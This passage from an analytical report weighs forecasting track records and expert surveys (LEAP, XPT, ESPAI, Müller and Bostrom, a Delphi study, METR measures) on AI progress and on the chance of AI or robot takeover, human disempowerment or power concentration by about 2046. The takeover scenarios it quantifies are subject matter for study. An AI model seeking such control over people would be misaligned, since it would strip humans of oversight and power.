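Predictions of human-level AI are a closer comparison for the claim about robots than forecasts about satellites or tanks. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when such AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

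This clustering suggests that the dates reflected something other than evidence about AI. Twenty years is soon enough to interest readers but far enough away that few will check whether the prediction came true. People who expect a breakthrough in two centuries may also see no reason to publish a date, so collections of published predictions could miss them.

Still, a forecast that always stays the same distance away can come from sound reasoning. Someone who believes that AI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing new, should always put the date by which AI is as likely as not to have arrived about twenty years ahead, because 1 − 0.965²⁰ is about 51%. That date would move back by a year every year even though the person's view stayed the same.

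The failed predictions show that an expert's confident date for AI deserves little weight. Sceptics sometimes also cite them as evidence that AI will not arrive in the next twenty years, but they are much weaker evidence for that, because we would see a series of premature predictions whether AI eventually arrived or never did. People who say "not in the next two decades" also choose the same convenient distance, and are equally unlikely to have their forecast checked. There is better data on how well today's AI forecasters have done on shorter-term questions.

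### Political forecasts over 25 years

A claim about who will be in control is partly political, so the record of long-range political forecasts is also relevant. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether national borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

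These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better:

| | Nuclear powers | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always giving the actual rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always giving 0% | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The actual rates of change were 12% for nuclear powers and 23% for borders. Nobody could have known these rates in advance, so beating a baseline that used them took skill. Predicting "no change" was the worst strategy in both subjects, even though change was uncommon.

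Accuracy depended more on the subject than on how far ahead the forecasts looked. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well forecasters separated events that happened from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear powers over 25 years, while the best score on borders over five years was 0.86.

This is good evidence that some 25-year forecasts can be useful, but Tetlock and colleagues chose their questions to give forecasters a fair chance. They asked about slow-moving changes with known warning signs, which occurred in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. The samples were small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to write zero. Nearly two-thirds of all answers were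 zero, and a study like this cannot distinguish justified zeros from careless ones.

Nuclear war is the nearest case to an event without precedent in the period. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. Had a nuclear war broken out in the first ten years, the specialists' average Brier score across the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a sudden catastrophe will always discredit the best forecasters if experts had dismissed the risk more than other people did. They recommend a logarithmic score for such risks because it penalizes near-zero probabilities far more heavily than the Brier score does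 when the event occurs.

Nobody can tell whether the risk of nuclear war during 25 years without one was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. With a 5% annual risk, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. The peaceful outcome therefore favours the tiny risk by a likelihood ratio of only about 3.6. Decades without a robot takeover leave the same kind of doubt about how likely a takeover was.

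Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years did not raise that figure enough for 10 and 25 years. A steady 1% chance per year adds up to 18% over twenty years (1 − 0.99²⁰). This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, which may not hold for a fast-changing technology. But a roboticist who feels sure that robots will not dominate humans in the next year, and gives the same probability for the next twenty years, is probably also failing to adjust enough for the longer period.

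### From new devices to changes in power

The US National Academies define technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, performance or spread of a machine, material, technique or process. That definition does not cover who commands whom. In assessing forecasts, Kott and Perconti did not require anyone to have used a technology in a real military mission, because that depends on political and military circumstances, which they wrote "deserve to be forecasted separately".

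Their forecast of an unmanned tank, for example, is true if one country has built and tested one, even if every army leaves such tanks in storage or requires a human officer to approve each shot. Irreversible control by machines, as defined earlier, would also depend on laws, rivalries between states and decisions by millions of people, which a prototype test doesn't measure.

The little evidence available suggests that a technology's effects are harder to predict than the technology itself. Wise found that predictions about effects were significantly less accurate. In Tetlock's study, specialists predicted better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons, where building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, but not on borders. Neither finding involves machines that might act against their owners, so this evidence is indirect.

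Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that AI systems able to run a country will exist by 2046. The overall probability that such systems end up in irreversible control is 0.75% if this would happen in 1% of cases, and 22.5% if it would happen in 30%. The record of past technology forecasts can help test the 75% estimate, but it is almost no help in choosing between 1% and 30%.

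## Reading the expert surveys: questions, wording and answers

The record of past technology forecasts gives little guidance on whether capable machines would end up in control. Surveys of experts at least deal with AI and its dangers directly, and people on both sides of the argument quote them. But each result is one group's answer to one question, and a different group or a slightly different question can produce a very different number. Before using a survey, a reader should check:

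- whom the researchers invited, and how they chose them
- how many people answered the particular question, which may be far fewer than took the survey
- what event the question described, and what people had to assume when answering
- the date by which the event had to happen
- the exact wording, and the form in which people had to answer

A survey's full report is a better source for these details than a summary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes a blog post about one survey for leaving out nuance in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the subject, since it sells superforecasters' predictions and the survey question was when AI would beat their benchmark, but checking the full report is still sound advice.

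### LEAP's forecasts of AGI and its effects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts new questions to its expert panel, LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the US population, but this may not correct for an unusual interest in forecasting.

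Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists under the definition given earlier. The median expert and the median superforecaster both answered 80%. The institute also asked what year this would happen, if it happened at all. The median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. They gave that assumption an 80% chance, so the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, which becomes 20% overall. These results are approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

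A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The AGI definition leaves out physical work, so AGI in this sense could arrive while robots still did laundry poorly. The institute covered robotics in a separate wave.

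One question in Wave 8 covers the next 20 years, as the claim about robots does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what AI's overall effect on the United States would be over that period, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. These percentages are shares of respondents, and the question didn't collect the probability each respondent gave to a bad outcome. An expert who expected a positive effect may still have seen a 5% chance of disaster.

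Panel members also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture and 11% to the rise of humans, the top level. That level would presumably include both an AI takeover and a world in which AI cured most diseases and still followed human orders.

### LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe and authoritarian rule

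Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a catastrophe means the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panel members estimated the chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI in two scenarios for progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

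| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would reach the threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

Anyone who quotes the 10% has to mention that it assumes rapid progress. To get an overall figure, we would also need the probability of each scenario and an estimate of the risk if progress falls between them. An earlier LEAP result may not supply these probabilities, because its meaning was disputed. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The institute reworded the result after a reader objected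 that it misreported the answers. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the dispute over whether 23% was the probability of rapid progress or the share of the panel expected to choose that description in 2030. These can differ greatly, since a person who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

Wave 9 also covered authoritarian rule, which bears on the "rule by a few" version of the claim. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040 but, assuming rapid AI progress, gave a roughly 25% chance that it would reach four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Experts who gave higher figures argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and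 repression.

This is still a long way from rule by a few as defined earlier. An authoritarian government can depend on human soldiers and officials, and its subjects may one day remove it. The definition also requires that more than half of the world's population be affected. Even if the two new authoritarian states were India and the United States, the four countries together have only about two-fifths of today's world population.

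A related worry appears in a survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. The experts' top concerns included democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. Naming these concerns doesn't show how likely the experts thought either outcome was.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave participants months to think and argue, unlike an ordinary survey. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Over four stages, they exchanged reasons and revised their answers. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, and used reciprocal scoring for outcomes that nobody could check soon.

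The groups still disagreed about AI after the discussion. AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%. For 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, although one initially gave 21.9%.

The choice of event affected the estimates almost as much as the choice of group. The superforecasters' figure for 2100 was 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for the death of more than 10% of humanity. Their estimate of extinction also more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI, or AI with a similarly large effect on the economy, would exist by 2070. In 2022, they therefore gave extinction a low probability partly because they doubted that such AI would arrive, rather than because they were confident that people could control it.

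The gap does not show which group was right. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that both experts and superforecasters have recently expected AI to progress too slowly.

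### How wording changes the answers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) shows the effect of wording especially well because its organizers gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. A journal published the results in October 2025, so an article that cites them as a 2025 survey is reporting opinions from two years earlier. The delay matters because, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

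One group of researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better should also be able to do every occupation better. But the second group gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2116, 69 years later than the first group's equivalent date of 2047 for tasks.

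Grace and colleagues do not know why the question about tasks produced a date of 2047 and the question about occupations produced 2116. Before answering about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last that machines could do. This may have brought difficult cases to mind. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Sceptics and alarmed readers can each accurately quote a date from the same survey to support their view.

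The form of the answer also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the probability that machines would beat humans at every task within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. They asked others for the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away (2057) in the first version and 17 years away (2040) in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The claim about robots covers the period to 2046, and only the second version makes such machines more likely than not to be possible by then.

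Superforecasters in the XPT also gave different forecasts depending on the wording. They gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, but in a survey after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.75% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in a single year by 2070.

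Estimates of very small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how a question is asked. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the wording of a question in a 2023 survey by the institute changed people's estimates of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000, enough to turn 5% into about 1 in 15 million. People have no everyday experience of telling such numbers apart, so a survey result of 0.01% or 1% for a robot takeover may depend more on the answer format than on what respondents believe about robots.

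Surveys sometimes use the same name for different things. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. ESPAI uses the term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, surveyed in 2012 and 2013, gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance, and the ESPAI date was 2047. The later date does not show that experts became more cautious, since the later survey set a much harder test.

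Questions about robots can be unclear too. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a panel that estimated in 2020 and 2021 what percentage of the time spent on household tasks machines could take over. For washing dishes, the answer was 47% within ten years. This could mean that every household saves about half the time, or that about half of households no longer wash dishes at all.

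### ESPAI's estimate of disempowerment

In the ESPAI question closest to the claim about robots, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave large probabilities. For example, if nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Both figures are valid, but comparing one survey's median with another's mean is misleading.

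These figures come from 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents, because the organizers gave each person only some of the questions. The organizers asked about extremely bad outcomes in more than one way, and depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 51% must come from a different wording than the one with the median of 5%, since at least half of the answers to that one were 5% or lower.

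In 2023, 68% of respondents thought machines that beat humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Grace and colleagues point out that their survey respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting or knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. This matters more for the question about disempowerment than for one about folding laundry, because a researcher who trains robots has experience relevant to the laundry question but may have no special knowledge of how governments lose power.

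### How the choice of people changes the answers

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to answer the same questions. One asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be if high-level machine intelligence existed:

| Group | People invited | People who answered | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
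| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 18% |

People at the AGI conferences gave the highest estimate and were the most willing to answer, so they supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The 8% figure better reflects the views of leading AI researchers than the 18% figure, though it comes from a small sample of 29 people. The study's best-known result, that experts see about a one-in-three chance of a bad outcome, adds to the 18% a further 13% for outcomes that would be bad on balance but not catastrophic.

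Some of the people who refused had strong views, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether the survey was missing others like him, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered. Two of the three were from the group of most-cited authors and expected human-level machine intelligence sooner than that group's average. Three people are far too few to show that refusals did not affect the results.

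The averages also left out anyone who ticked "never". Only 4% did so when asked for the year with a 50% chance, but 16.5% did for a 90% chance. The median of 2075 for a 90% chance therefore reflects only the respondents who named a year.

An even stronger selection effect appears in a survey of people who attended a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, and he based the talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the survey, which used an adapted version of ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times ESPAI's mean of 16.2%.

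People who attend an evening talk about such a book are not a typical group, and the surveys also differed in other ways. Kestin and Soares told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, and they asked for ranges instead of exact numbers. They counted every answer of "under 5%" as 2.5%, even if the person's real estimate was one in a million. The surveys were also separated by more than two years of AI progress.

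Another of their questions was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several surveys used the same wording, so the answers are easier to compare. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Because the wording was the same, most of the difference must come from who was asked and when.

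The talk raised the mean estimate of extinction or disempowerment to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 gave higher estimates. These results cover only the 89 people who answered both times, out of about 180 in the room.

Selection can also matter within a group of experts. In all three ESPAI surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to beat humans at every task significantly sooner than those with one from North America. A survey that sampled more people from one of these groups would produce a different date, even if each researcher's forecast stayed the same.

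### What "catastrophic" means over five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the most alarming numbers and the shortest horizon. It reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, held in late 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. This reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues and clears up some misunderstandings, although people can still share a mistake.

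The experts judged 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organizations and governments took no additional steps to address AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and the estimate for the concentration of power and benefits was 18.0%. With practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, these two estimates fell to 12% and 11%.

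These numbers are much higher than LEAP's, largely because the two studies define catastrophe differently. LEAP's median expert gave AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 even under rapid progress, but LEAP's definition requires the death of more than 10% of humanity, which is over 800 million people. The Delphi study required only a million deaths, $100 billion in financial loss, or a severe loss of democracy or privacy. LEAP has a separate question about a "major harm event", meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage caused by AI. Experts gave that a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance by 2031, which is much closer to the Delphi figures.

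Combining the 18 risks as if they were independent would also be wrong. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the outcomes are probably correlated and they did not ask the experts for a combined probability. The experts also rated only the risks within their expertise, so each figure is based on answers from fewer than 272 people.

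When researchers cite an estimate, they can leave out which group gave it. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the XPT gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That was the specialists' estimate, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%.

### Comparing the questions with the claim

The claim about robots has three parts: domination, by robots, within two decades. None of the survey questions below covers all three.

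| Question | Does it concern domination? | By robots? | By what date? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP: does AGI exist? | No, ability at non-physical work | AI, with or without a body | 2100 | 80% |
| LEAP: AI's effect on the United States | No, good or bad effects overall | Any AI | About 2046 | 57.5% of experts expect a positive effect |
| LEAP: AI catastrophe | No, deaths of over 10% of people | Any AI | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1% by 2050 if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
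| LEAP: authoritarian states | In part, people ruling other people | No | 2040 | 25% for four or more if progress is rapid |
| XPT: extinction | Only if humans die out | Any AI | 2100 | 3% for AI specialists, 0.38% for superforecasters |
| Müller and Bostrom: effect of machine intelligence | Only as part of "existential catastrophe" | Any AI | None | Mean of 18%, if such machines exist |
| ESPAI: extinction or disempowerment | Yes, combined with extinction | Any AI | None | Median of 5%, mean of 16.2% |
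| Kestin and Soares: the same, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Yes, combined with extinction | Any AI | None | Mean of 50.5% before the talk |
| Saeri and colleagues: dangerous capabilities | In part, among many kinds of harm | Any AI | 2030 | 21.5% without further action |

An older poll, described by Müller and Bostrom, asked about takeover more directly. In about 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, among other things, about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial, but they gave neither a probability nor a date. More recently, thirteen members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first.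 Their question was clearly about takeover, but the group was very small and the deadline is more than fifty years after 2046.

The answer to a survey question about deaths can be too high or too low as an estimate of the probability that robots will dominate humans. A war in which generals used AI weapons to kill a billion people could count as an AI catastrophe, even though humans gave every order. If people gradually handed all important decisions to machines and nobody died, that would not count. Because either event can happen without the other, the probability of catastrophe doesn't set a lower or upper limit on the probability of domination.

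ESPAI's question about disempowerment is closer, but it is hard to use because it gives no date. Someone who gives 5% to permanent disempowerment or extinction at any time cannot consistently give more than 5% to the same thing happening by 2046, but they could give much less if they expect the danger to come later. The 5% limit also does not apply exactly to irreversible control as defined earlier, which requires only that nobody could take power back within a year. Machines might have that kind of control in 2046 and lose it in 2060, in which case the disempowerment would not be permanent.

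Using the date of AGI instead adds an unstated assumption about control. Someone who argues that robots will not take over by 2046 because experts expect AGI in 2050 is assuming that machines could not gain control without AGI. If they also argue that a takeover is likely soon after 2050, they are assuming that machines able to do most jobs would stop obeying people. The AGI forecasts support neither assumption, because panel members were judging what machines could do at work.

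These questions also do not distinguish machines with bodies from other AI systems. If "robots" means only machines with bodies, an estimate for AI in general is only a maximum for robots, since a takeover by physical robots under AI control is one way AI could take over.

In an October 2023 survey, the median answer among 1,321 AI researchers was a 5% chance that AI would someday cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The headline "Experts see a 5% chance of robots taking over in the next 20 years" would misreport this result by replacing AI with robots, leaving out extinction and adding a deadline that the researchers never considered.

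## Checking the record of the people surveyed

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century range from well under 1% to about 25%, depending partly on which group the researchers asked. One way to choose between the groups is to trust the one that has predicted AI best so far, and enough forecasts can now be checked to try this.

### How the XPT forecasters scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament (XPT) had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the scores. On AI, both superforecasters and experts had expected too little progress. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what then happened:

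| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this treats the questions as independent. The same improvement in language models probably caused all four results, so anyone who underestimated it would have done badly on every question. If the four results count as one observation, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

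An earlier test had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers also underestimated it at first but were better calibrated by the second year, when the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd did best.

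The XPT experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology, where both groups expected more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes, and experts 0.60 million.

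In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. The AI specialists may have done better because they knew the technology, or because specialists are generally optimistic about their own field and that optimism happened to be right for AI but not for hydrogen. Four AI outcomes and two climate outcomes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Across all 38 questions, the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

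Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned improbable events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change method, but none that they beat the trend method.

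A group median is therefore a better guide than the number given by any one forecaster, however distinguished. The success of "no change" supports the claim about robots less than it seems to, because on the AI benchmarks a forecast of no change would have missed all the progress that the participants underestimated.

### Short-run accuracy and views on 2100

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters did not consistently see more or less danger by 2100 than inaccurate ones.

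In the XPT, accurate forecasters gave neither lower nor higher estimates of the risk than inaccurate ones. This result does not support the argument that robots will not take over because the best forecasters consider the risk tiny, or the opposing argument that the people who foresaw AI's progress are the ones who fear it.

The finding is evidence against a strong relation between forecasting skill and views on long-term risk, but a modest one could exist in either direction. If the analysis included all 169 participants, sampling error would allow a true correlation of up to about 0.15, positive or negative, because the standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly 1/√166, or 0.08. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which weakens any correlation. If only 40% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a correlation of 0.15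 between scores and views would correspond to one of 0.15 / √0.4, or about 0.24, between lasting skill and views.

The 38 questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at predicting AI, and the few AI questions are too closely related to one another to give a reliable score of their own.

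The next group of XPT questions won't resolve until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in favour of the experts, and if he doesn't, it will be 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, in favour of the superforecasters.

Other questions for 2030 concern computer research spending, employment and the share of US GDP that comes from software. Scoring the answers should show whether people who predict well over three years also predict well over eight. Eight years is still less than half the two decades that the claim about robots covers, and nobody will be able to score the forecasts for 2100 in time to use them.

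### Later forecasts by the LEAP panel

Some of LEAP's forecasts can already be compared with events. In 2025 its experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. These are seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Murphy and colleagues report that the median forecast for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

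In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, and Terence Tao discussed it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

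The wording "solve or substantially assist" covers both proofs. Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute who deserves credit for the method, but the question does not depend on who came first. As worded, it requires only a solution, not the award of the prize. If the resolution criteria required the prize, a proof from September 2026 could not count by the end of 2027, because the Clay Institute's rules impose a wait of at least two years after publication.

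On that wording, a forecast of 10% by 2027 has a Brier penalty of 0.81, and one of 60% by 2040 has a penalty of 0.16. One such miss is weak evidence, but the panel also underestimated AI on other mathematical and programming tasks.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more on its three easier tiers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest tier. That score does not formally settle a question about the easier tiers, but it leaves little doubt that the experts' median forecast of 75% was too low.

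The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports experts' forecasts of AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecasts, from a survey in late 2025, were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, apparently five years early, but this result is less clear than it looks.

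A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% on every problem would solve about two on average, but it would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model does so rises as more models try. The experts were probably too cautious, but three extra problems are weak evidence that they were off by five years.

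### The forecast for METR's measure

LEAP also asked about METR's measure of AI ability, which is how long a software task can take a human and still be completed by a model at a set success rate. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best result at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted.

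The experts forecast growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. That was roughly the average pace from 2019 to 2025, but progress had recently been faster. The experts seem to have extended the long-run trend and given little weight to the latest results.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that seemed too low even though it adjusted for the recent pace of progress. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend. By early March, METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

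Since then, models have become too capable for METR's older tests to measure well. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 in June but could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks results above 16 hours as unreliable and cautions that METR does not measure every new model.

METR's latest tests, described in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The report gives no success rate, so its figure can't be compared directly with a forecast of the task length models can complete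 with 80% success.

A rough calculation still suggests that the LEAP forecast was far too low. Starting from 3.1 hours in May, a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 14 hours by the end of December. Even the slower pace implied by the experts' forecast gives nearly 7. The median forecast for when a model would reach 8 hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. On the recent trend, a model would have reached 8 hours in October 2026. The superforecasters were closer than the experts, unlike in the XPT.

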